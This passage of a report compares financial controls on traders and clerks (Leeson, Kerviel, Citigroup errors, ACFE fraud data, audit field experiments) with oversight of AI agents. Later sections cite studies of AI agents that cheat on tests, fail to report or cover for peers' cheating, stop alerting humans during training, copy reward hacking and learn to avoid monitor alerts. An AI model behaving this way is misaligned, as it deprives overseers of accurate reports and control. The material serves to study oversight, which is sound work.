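| Snowden | Only the secrets his work required | An administrator's access to files | His security clearance | Newspaper articles |

The three traders defeated their limits in essentially the same way, by falsifying records that their banks partly relied on to calculate their positions. Leeson had the most direct control over his records because he ran the office that kept them. Kerviel and Adoboli had no formal power over their back offices, but they could enter false trades and persuade staff to accept them. A purchase card is safer because the card network records the real price at the time of sale, regardless of what the clerk later enters in the ledger.

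Separating the two offices is therefore necessary but not enough. UBS's operations staff saw their job mainly as helping traders clear discrepancies, and some middle-office staff hoped to become traders themselves. Junior staff also expected many discrepancies from Adoboli's desk, so each new one seemed normal. Kerviel's fraud came out only when someone checked his story with the other party to the trade, much as an accounts office phones a supplier to confirm new bank details.

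Supervisors took reassurance from profits they should have questioned. A trader who earns far more than the permitted activity can yield is probably doing something else. Tracey McDermott, the British regulator's head of enforcement, made this criticism of UBS, according to Finextra's *UBS fined £29.7 million by FSA over rogue trading incident*. A spending limit on a clerk avoids this problem, because a clerk who overspends does not appear to be making money for the department.

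### Which failures needed a human motive

Money mattered to some of these people. Kerviel earned €48,500 a year and asked for a €600,000 bonus for 2007, ten times his previous one. The bank's inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled anything. Leeson was due a £450,000 bonus, but the official inquiry could not determine his motives, according to The Independent. In his memoir, Leeson wrote that he first hid a loss to cover up a colleague's mistake. At his trial, Adoboli blamed the culture at UBS, according to Huffington Post's *UBS Fined £29.7m Over Rogue Trader Kweku Adoboli* (2012).

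The hope of winning back losses can make a sanction counterproductive. Suppose a trader has hidden a loss of £10 million and expects dismissal and prison if anyone finds it. Losing another £10 million would make the punishment only a little worse, while winning £10 million would erase the loss. The threat that should have prevented the first breach now gives the trader a reason to keep betting. This fits Leeson's last months well. It doesn't explain Kerviel's final bets, because he had ended 2007 with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion.

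Snowden said he acted from conviction, and he gave up a well-paid job and risked a long prison sentence. Larger fines or bonuses would probably not have changed his mind. Restricting which files he could open would have worked regardless of his beliefs.

The weaknesses in the controls did not depend on these motives. UBS's reports would have gone to the wrong supervisor even if every trader had been honest, and an honest administrator with Snowden's access could have leaked files by accident. Motives explain why these people exploited the weaknesses, but a different agent might do the same things for other reasons or by mistake. Human motives also made some of the people responsible for checking less effective, such as the Barings auditors who feared losing a star trader.

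### How much case reports can prove

Case reports describe in detail how a control can fail, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Investigators wrote about these four people because the damage was enormous. Nobody publishes an inquiry when a system refuses a trader's excessive bet, so we cannot use these cases to estimate what share of breaches such controls prevent. In 2005, a manager at Société Générale caught Kerviel with an unauthorized position of about €10 million and reprimanded him, but we know this only because of what Kerviel did later.

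Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 74 alerts about Kerviel came over about 20 months, or fewer than four a month. His division had 143 traders, and if each of the others had caused one alert a month, fewer than 3% of the alerts would have concerned him. The inspection report doesn't give the number for other traders, so we can't tell how unusual his record looked at the time. The inspectors searched the bank's other trading businesses for the techniques Kerviel had used and found no second fraud, which suggests that those techniques would have been a better signal than the number of alerts.

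The investigators may also have their own interests. Société Générale investigated a fraud in which it was both the victim and the employer of the negligent supervisors. A criminal investigation prevented its inspectors from questioning the trading assistant who had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, and PwC did not formally review the inspectors' work. According to Mediapart, Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew about his excesses, and they denied it. The courts held him alone criminally responsible. The fictitious trades are well established, but what each manager suspected is much less certain.

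### Lessons for AI agents

An AI agent can exceed a limit that depends on its own records even without greed or shame. Like a three-way match, a spending cap therefore needs separate records. The principal should calculate total spending from the bank's or supplier's records and keep copies of earlier data, since one such copy exposed Kerviel.

Alerts need the same independence. Kerviel had to invent each excuse and forge documents by hand, whereas a language model can produce a fluent explanation for any discrepancy within seconds. A reviewer should therefore close an alert only after confirming the facts with someone other than the agent. The agent should not be able to close alerts or choose who receives them, and the system should block further transactions while the reviewer checks.

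## Honest mistakes that passed approval

Kerviel had to deceive the people who checked his trades, but an honest mistake can pass approval even when nobody hides anything, because the approver may share the misunderstanding that caused it. Between 2020 and 2024, three errors at the US bank Citigroup got past the people or warnings meant to stop them, and nobody involved was dishonest. Many failures of AI agents are also errors rather than disloyalty, so these cases may be a better guide to those failures than the cases of rogue traders.

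### The Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank, part of Citigroup, was administering a $1.8 billion loan from a group of lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon wanted to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The loan itself was not due for another three years.

According to the Second Circuit Court of Appeals' *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), the easiest way to pay this interest in Citibank's loan software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. Otherwise, the software would send it to the lenders.

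The payment needed a "maker" to enter it, a "checker" to review the entry and a senior manager to give final approval. To keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, but filled in only the one labelled "principal". The checker and the manager saw that entry and, like the maker, believed it was enough. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but this alarmed nobody because the warning would have been true even if only the interest were leaving.

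Citibank discovered the next day that it had sent the lenders about $900 million, most of which was its own money. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. They had a strong reason to refuse, because Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loans were trading at 20% to 30% of face value. A trial court let them keep the money, but the appeal court overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Reversing a payment can therefore take more than two years even when the recipients are easy to find and still have the money.

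### How much a second reviewer adds

If three reviewers each independently miss 10% of errors, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. The Revlon reviewers' mistakes were not independent, because they all held the same false belief about the software.

The effect of such correlated error is easy to calculate for two reviewers. Suppose each misses a share p of errors. Give each reviewer a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus p². Their correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance:

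r = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss a share p = 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, the share rises to 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. Dividing the share that gets past both by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed.

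| Correlation of misses | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| 0.14 | 23% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

More reviewers of the same kind help very little. One way to model a correlation of 0.5 is to assume that the reviewers judge half of all errors as one person would and the other half independently. They miss 10% of the first half, or 5% of all errors, no matter how many reviewers there are. In this model, adding a third reviewer lowers the share of errors missed only from 5.5% to 5.05%.

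A reviewer who errs differently would be better, even a fairly bad one. A reviewer who misses half of all errors, but independently of the first reviewer, lowers the joint miss rate to 5%. That is slightly better than adding one who misses only 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

The formula also takes p as given, although reviewers may relax when they know that someone else is checking. If two reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 each start to miss 20% of errors, 12% of errors will get past both, which is more than a single careful reviewer would miss.

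Nuclear engineers have used nearly the same arithmetic since the 1980s to estimate how often operators make two errors in a row. The rows in the table correspond to the standard levels of dependence in their handbook, where "high" means a correlation (r) of 0.5. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) says the handbook gave no documented basis for these values. Yang and Park tried to estimate them from student operators running a simulated reactor, and got results from 20% to 100% for different pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about two people approving a payment.

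Engineers have a better idea of when one error makes another more likely. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip, such as pressing the wrong button while understanding the situation, doesn't make an error at the next step more likely, but someone who makes a mistake because they misunderstand the situation will probably err again until new information corrects them. A different crew may not help, because people in the same organization can share a mindset. Whaley and Kelly base this on psychological research and apply it to control rooms, but it fits the Revlon payment well. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Comparing the money coming in with the money going out would have exposed the error, since Revlon had sent only enough for the interest.

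### 711 warnings

The second error began on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, when a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The usual alternative to entering orders by hand was unavailable, so the trader typed this one directly into the order system. The system had one field for an order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field by mistake. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

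The trader checked the order but looked at only one field, which normally showed the total value. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's notice of May 2024, the price feed for that field was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks and fined the firm alongside the FCA, distinguishes two kinds of limit behind these warnings: hard blocks, which stop a trade and which the trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which produce a warning that the trader can override. The desk had a $100 million soft block on an order's total value, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and stated only that the system could not find the total because it lacked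 market data. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down. A final window showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | What happened | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The trader filled in the wrong field | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single stocks | Stopped 58 orders | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings and final window | The trader clicked through | $196 billion |
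| Entry to the trading algorithm | Seven orders failed because of missing data or closed markets | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Halted 242 orders | About $25 billion |
| Cancellation | The trader noticed the error | None, but $1.4 billion already sold |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, which limited how much it sold in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

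The people monitoring the trades did not stop the error either. The responsible team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. That desk was busy calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the error by chance, while using a separate risk system to check a junior colleague's entry. The system showed a position of minus $800 million and falling, when it should have shown plus $1.075 billion.

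A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it at the start. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a block in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion, but nobody had extended it to London. London had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock. Like the clerk's limit per purchase, this did not cap the total, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion.

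Another limit made the system suspend trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error. Within two weeks of the error, the firm restored the 5% threshold, added a $4 billion hard block on the total and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

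### Fifteen zeros

The third error involved the largest sum but did the least damage. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. No regulator or court has published a description of the error. The details come from *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times that relies on an internal document and unnamed people.

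Four payments to a customer's account in Brazil had triggered a check for possible sanctions violations. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, so its technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, also missed them, and neither the bank nor the newspaper has explained why.

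A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit. The bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the bank told Lake that other preventive controls would have stopped any from leaving. That is plausible, since the sum was far larger than everything the bank owned.

The same month, an employee in another division pasted an account number into the dollar amount field and nearly moved about $6 billion to a customer's account, according to The Standard's *Citi copy paste error almost sent US6 billion to wealth account*. The bank found that error the next business day. It has since introduced a companywide tool for vetting unusually large payments and automated the process behind the $81 trillion credit.

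The Irish Times reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023. We cannot judge from these figures how well second approvals work, because we do not know how many errors approvers caught. Banks also do not have to report near misses, so nobody can reliably compare Citigroup with its competitors.

### Blocks, warnings and AI agents

A warning only gives the same person another look at a decision they already think is right. In the formula, the second look is highly correlated with the first, so it adds little. A hard block works whether or not anyone reads it or understands what has gone wrong. A heavier penalty could at most have encouraged more care, since the trader had nothing to gain from a $444 billion order.

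A hard block at $4 billion would still have let the trader place an order almost 70 times too large. A much lower limit would stop some legitimate trades, so warnings remain useful for orders that are unusual but not disastrous. These warnings would probably work better if the trader had to type in the expected total and the system compared it with the actual one. The typed total would give the system information about what the trader intended, which it doesn't get when the trader consents by clicking "OK".

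A block can also cause errors elsewhere. The sanctions check stopped a legitimate payment of $280, and an employee trying to work around the resulting fault ended up using the screen with 15 zeros. All three errors happened on unusual routes: a simulated loan repayment, an order typed in by hand and a backup screen. An organization therefore needs to enforce its limits on these routes too, especially since an AI agent may look for another way to finish its task when blocked.

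An AI agent could read all 711 warnings in a moment, so their number would matter less. But it could take the −58,000,000 in the broken field as confirmation, and a second model that read only that field might well make the same mistake. Experiments are needed to find out how often different models share errors. A human approver may not add much protection either, if they approve an agent's requests out of habit.

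Checking a payment against separate records makes shared errors less likely, but the system should refuse the payment if those records are unavailable. When the London order system lost its price feed, it replaced its most useful warning with a missing-data message that the trader could override, instead of refusing the order.

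## How workplace fraud is detected

Probably the largest collection of ordinary workplace fraud cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people deliberately misused their employer's money or property to enrich themselves. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. Official inquiries don't show how workplace fraud is usually detected, because they examine only a few enormous losses.

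### Tips and other methods

Tips first revealed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. About 55% of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from suppliers.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Typical duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 |
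| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months | $133,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months | $163,000 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months | $135,000 |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months | $138,000 |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months | $66,000 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months | $334,000 |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months | $500,000 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months | $125,000 |
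| Other | 5% | – | – |

The losses in the table are rough and come from a smaller group of 1,044 cases. The median of $500,000 for frauds that the employer learned about from the police is based on 32 cases, and a chart in the same study gives it as $890,000.

Account reconciliation, automated monitoring and surveillance found frauds fastest, typically after six to eight months, but together they found only 10% of the cases. Speed matters because losses grow with time, from a median of $40,000 for frauds that lasted up to six months to $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. ACFE concludes that active methods can find fraud up to four times as fast as waiting for an accident, a confession or a call from the police. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of active methods, because the police tend to find frauds that the employer's own methods have already missed.

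### Which cases get into the study

In mid-2025 ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest fraud each had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Asking only for the largest case pushes the reported losses up, since 29% of the respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in two years.

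The study also leaves out undetected fraud. As ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) acknowledges, known losses are an imperfect measure of total losses because fraud involves concealment. The study leaves out tips that uncovered no fraud too, so its figures don't show how often a tip is right.

ACFE compares organizations that had a particular control with those that did not. In organizations with surprise audits, the median loss was $74,000 and the typical fraud lasted 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months in those without them. The median loss was $84,000 with management review and $186,000 without it, and $70,000 with proactive data monitoring and $150,000 without it. But organizations with a code of conduct also lost half as much as those without one, and a code is unlikely to save as much money as surprise audits do. Organizations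 that have a code probably differ in other ways. For example, larger organizations were more likely to have each of the 18 controls, including a code. Experiments that assign audits at random give better evidence of what an audit achieves.

ACFE's claim about training is weaker still. ACFE reports that 71% of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud had received fraud training, and concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip. But 67% of the organizations trained their employees, so we would expect a figure near 67% even if training made no difference.

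About half of the cases (49%) involved at least two people, and losses in those cases were much larger. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. Schemes typically lasted 12 months regardless of the number of perpetrators, so groups took money faster. Part of the reason may be that larger thefts need more people, but colluders can also defeat segregation of duties.

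### Who exposes fraud at large companies

Most of ACFE's cases are thefts from an employer. When a large company instead defrauds its investors, the managers who would normally investigate may be the culprits. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator, only 6%.

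The employees' share is close to the roughly 24% implied by ACFE's figures, in which tips reveal 43% of frauds and employees provide 55% of tips. People whose job was to find fraud discovered only 35% of the cases before 2002, when Congress tightened auditing rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and slightly more than half afterwards.

Dyck and colleagues describe a "paradox of whistle blowing": employees gain little by exposing a fraud, yet they do so more often than short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls. They attribute this to employees' better access to information. Controls that rely on incentives to report wrongdoing therefore do little unless the people with those incentives can also see the wrongdoing.

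*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected. It uses the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which the firm's former clients came under extra scrutiny. Suppose this scrutiny exposes fraud at 9 of every 100 former clients, while ordinary detection exposes it at only 3 of every 100 other companies. If both groups commit fraud equally often, ordinary detection finds a third of it, or less if the extra scrutiny also missed some.

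They estimate that one third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. A 2014 draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, put the detected share at one quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. The one-third estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and it may not apply to clerks who steal. If it did, the 43% of detected frauds that tips reveal would be about 14% of all workplace frauds.

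The number of cases a method finds is also a poor guide to how much money it saves. According to *Fraud Power Laws*, the largest 20% of detected misstatements that inflated companies' income account for 92% of the total amount. Losses in ACFE's data are similarly uneven, with an average 14 times the median. A control that finds many small thefts but misses one huge fraud may therefore save less money than its share of cases suggests.

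### Why colleagues speak up

A colleague who notices that a clerk always insists on handling one supplier personally, or that a delivery never arrived, may report it out of conscience, because of a grievance against the clerk, or for a reward. Only 14% of the organizations in ACFE's study offered rewards, and their median loss was barely lower than that of the others. US law offers much larger rewards by letting people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that such incentives influence detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

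Employees can also lose their jobs for speaking up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing. These people are generally employees, and it is often unclear whether contractors are also protected.

An employee's behavior can arouse suspicion before anyone finds direct evidence of fraud. In 84% of ACFE's cases, the perpetrator showed at least one warning sign. The most common were living beyond one's means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (17%). Cases in which the perpetrator refused to take holidays, as Kerviel did, were less common but had a median loss of $250,000.

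These percentages don't show how useful the signs are for spotting a thief. Plenty of honest people have money trouble, and ACFE has no comparison group of honest employees. The examiners also described the perpetrators after learning they were guilty, which may have made ordinary behavior look suspicious.

### When the colleagues are AI agents

Most personal warning signs disappear if an AI agent does the clerk's job, because it has no car, debts or divorce. The department can still get the kind of check that an employee's holiday provides by giving the agent's work to a different model for a week and comparing the results. This is much easier than replacing an experienced employee.

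Customers and suppliers can still complain. They provide almost a third of tips, and an unpaid supplier will object whether a person or a model runs the accounts office. But the complaint has to reach someone other than the agent. If the agent that failed to pay also answers the supplier's emails, it may dismiss the complaint because of the same mistake. Outsiders also rarely complain about errors in their favor, so an overpaid supplier may keep quiet.

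A department can log everything an AI agent does through its tools, which it could never do with a clerk. But a log helps detect fraud only if a person or program compares it with other evidence. Kerviel's bank also had records of his trades. Reconciliation and automated monitoring make these comparisons even when no one is suspicious.

These two methods found only 8% of the frauds in ACFE's study, so they would have to find many more if tips from employees disappeared. The figure may understate their effect, because an error that reconciliation catches in the first month never becomes a fraud case. But they detect a problem only when it makes the records disagree. If an AI agent keeps choosing a needlessly expensive supplier, the order, receipt and invoice will all match. A colleague who knows what the goods should cost might notice, and if the colleagues are also AI agents, one of them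 would have to report it.

### Do AI agents report one another?

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested this on teams of three AI agents running the same model. Each agent had a coding task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In 140 of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had cheated on its own task. About 30% of the agents mentioned this cheating in their final report to the user without being asked.

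Reporting rates varied widely around the average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the cheating in 87% to 97% of cases, whereas the five models from other companies did so in 0% to 20%. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its failure to report is not evidence that it chose to cover for a colleague. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the chat made no reliable difference to the reporting rate, which was 31% with that notice and 29% without it.

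The two models that usually reported cheating never cheated, while the other five cheated in most of their attempts. If this pattern holds more widely, a team of copies of one model will reliably report cheating mainly when there is little of it to report. An organization could instead have agents from different developers watch each other, but it would first have to test whether each agent reports what it sees.

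Asking for reports makes them much more common. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants simple tasks, such as checking a reservation, using a simulated web page. Some pages contained a note telling another AI system to do something harmful and conceal it. Without instructions to report such notes, the assistants mentioned an incoming message to their user in only 36 of 128 sessions, and one model accounted for 29 of these. When one added sentence asked them to report messages for other AI agents, they did so in 127 of 128 sessions.

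Reporting was less reliable when the note was in a simple letter-substitution code. With the added sentence, the assistants reported the note in 70 of 128 sessions (about 55%), up from 0. Some of the remaining failures happened because a provider's filter blocked the session. Guey and colleagues also point out that the request may have made the assistants inspect the page more carefully, so part of the increase may come from noticing more notes rather than from greater willingness to report them.

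A reporting rule can also produce false alarms. In 128 sessions that had the reporting rule but no planted message, an automatic scoring rule flagged 11 responses (9%) as mentioning one. Some of these flags may be scoring errors, so the true rate of false reports could be well below 9%. At a 9% rate, an agent that handled 10,000 tasks and correctly reported the 100 that contained a harmful message would also make about 890 false reports, so only one report in ten would be true. Someone would have to check every report and might soon stop reading carefully. The scoring rule also flagged 30 unsupported warnings of harm. Two AI judges both reviewed 20 of these, and in none of them did both judges find that the assistant had made a false accusation.

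An AI agent has no job to lose, so it should have less to fear from reporting than an employee does. But whoever deploys it can replace it with a model that reports less, and training can make a model less likely to report even if nobody intends this. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and rewarded all of them for the group's results. At intervals during training, the study tested whether the agents would go along with wrongdoing and whether they would tell a human about it.

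The agents almost always refused to take part, but in two of three scenarios they largely stopped reporting. When other agents pressed them to join a simulated cyberattack, an agent alerted the human evaluators in 77% of runs early in training and in none by the end. For most of training, the agents still considered raising the alarm in their written reasoning in nearly every run. In the third scenario, managers wanted engineers to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% of the engineers refused at every stage, and the share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered to 68% and ended at 53%.

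Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, but they did not test this explanation. Their evidence comes from one training run of a fairly small model, but it shows that developers cannot assume an agent that refuses to do harm will also report others who try. The scenarios recreate a July 2026 incident in which isolated AI agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

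The timing of a report matters too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which large groups of AI agents shared a record of their work. An honest agent's warning worked if it came before the system accepted another agent's cheating, but largely failed afterwards. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but many agents that then saw the rejected work in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced the copying. A department should therefore hold a disputed payment while someone examines the report, because other agents may treat a completed payment as a precedent.

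### Recovery and dismissal

Detection often comes too late to get the money back. In ACFE's study, 56% of the organizations recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of their loss and 15% recovered all of it. A quarter of the organizations sued the perpetrator. Slightly more than half referred the case to the police, and 72% of these referrals led to a guilty plea or a conviction. Of the organizations that did not go to the police, 35% said they feared bad publicity.

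Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators overall, but only 52% of those who were owners or executives, compared with 75% of those who were ordinary employees. Twelve percent of the owners and executives received no punishment. After the fraud, 80% of the organizations changed their controls.

An AI agent cannot repay a loss, which makes fast detection even more valuable. Removing the agent also achieves less than dismissing a clerk if the department then starts another copy of the same model with the same instructions, because the new copy will probably make the same errors. But a fault in one copy is also a good reason to suspect the rest, so a department that catches an AI agent paying false invoices should check every other copy's payments. Checking every clerk's payments after catching one dishonest clerk would rarely be fair or worthwhile.

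## Field studies of audits, monitoring and discretion

Field experiments give better evidence of a control's effect than ACFE's comparisons between organizations, because they change the control for some people and not others, ideally at random. Any later difference between the two groups is then probably due to that change.

### Audits of village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical project cost just under $9,000. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the spending. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of projects. Olken raised the audit rate to 100% for 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts, and told the villagers about the audits before construction began.

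To measure theft, Olken needed evidence that the village teams could not falsify. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the reported cost as missing money. He had first built four short test roads to see how much material normally gets lost.

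About 28% of spending on the roads' main items was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that were certain to be audited. Olken estimates that guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, though the estimates range from five to nine depending on the method, and some of them could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the study, Olken calculated that the audits saved more than enough money to be cost-effective.

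Almost all of the audits' effect came from the threat of being audited. The engineers measured each road before the final audit, and villages that auditors had also visited during construction did no better than the others. Village officials had little reason to fear prison, because prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. The effect was largest in villages whose head faced an election within two years, where only about 6% of the money was missing.

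A lot of money went missing even when an audit was certain, partly because an audit does not always produce proof. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and would not have supported a prosecution. Some officials may also have switched to favors that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Olken thinks this was probably a substitute for theft, but the relatives may have been more reliable workers.

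The experiment covered one announced audit of one project. If the audits had continued for years, village teams might have learned which receipts satisfy an auditor, or become more honest as auditors got better at finding proof.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages, hundreds of people were invited to the meetings where the team explained its spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials, a much larger part of the budget, did not fall. Olken suggests that workers came to fight for their own pay, whereas no individual lost much from a thin layer of gravel. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out, because village officials could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

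The engineers would have learned just as much from their holes if an AI agent had bought the gravel. But most of the eight-point reduction came from people who changed their behavior before any auditor could act, and an AI agent might not do the same.

### Monitoring call centers and restaurants

A 2002 experiment by Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor isolated the effect of a threat more cleanly. They worked with a US telemarketing company whose employees solicited donations to nonprofits by phone. The study involved 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Because successful calls raised their pay, employees were tempted to report pledges that nobody had made, so the company phoned some of the supposed donors back. During the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported to the call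 centers. This changed the employees' apparent risk of being caught but not their opportunity to cheat.

A significant share of employees cheated more when the risk of being caught seemed lower, but many others did not. Those who did were more likely to think the company treated its staff badly. This doesn't show that better treatment would have made them honest, because the researchers did not vary how the company treated anyone. The study also covers only one company and one easily checked form of cheating.

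The company's own pay scheme had created the temptation. In a later experiment with more than 80 call-center workers, *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* found that paying workers for their performance relative to one another raised output but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. A principal that finds misconduct should therefore check what it rewards before paying for more monitoring. This applies to AI agents too, at least during training.

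Nagin's design would be easy to repeat with an AI agent. A developer could keep the agent's tools and tasks the same and vary only what it learns about the chance of detection. The result would hold for that model, but the next version might respond differently, just as the call-center employees differed from one another.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied more thorough monitoring at 392 restaurants in 38 US states. The restaurants installed software that looks for signs of theft by servers, such as cancelling a sale after the customer has paid in cash. Each week it sent managers a report naming the servers responsible for the most blatant cases. The vendor also ran the software on older sales records, so the researchers could see how much theft it would have flagged before the reports began.

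Flagged theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%, while weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%. One possible reason the revenue gain was more than 100 times larger is that the software could detect only a small part of all theft but deterred much more. Another is that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, which rose slightly as a share of the bill. Managers may also have had more time to improve service. *Cleaning House*, the version published in 2015, considers whether servers felt more fairly treated or more closely watched in general. The data cannot fully separate these explanations.

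Managers seldom fired anyone. Individual servers stole less than before, and their theft fell about as much as theft across whole restaurants, so replacing dishonest staff explains little of the drop. Servers with a record of flagged theft became more likely to leave, but not particularly in the two weeks after a report. Pierce and colleagues think most of those who left did so voluntarily because the job now paid less.

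The restaurants did not adopt the software at random, but installation dates depended on the vendor team's schedule, and restaurants with more theft did not get it noticeably earlier or later. The restaurants also began to receive performance rankings of their servers when they got the software. These rankings are unlikely to explain the improvement, because bartenders, who were not ranked, improved about as much as servers.

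A more serious weakness is that the study measured theft with the same software that was supposed to prevent it. A server who stopped cancelling sales and started taking bottles home would appear to have stopped stealing. Olken avoided this problem by measuring the roads separately from the audits, and anyone who monitors an AI agent needs a similar second measure. If developers train an agent until it triggers fewer alerts, it may have learned to behave better or only to avoid the alerts. The rise in revenue is also unlikely to carry over to AI agents, at least if it came from servers working harder for tips to replace lost income, since agents don't earn tips.

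### When the approver is the problem

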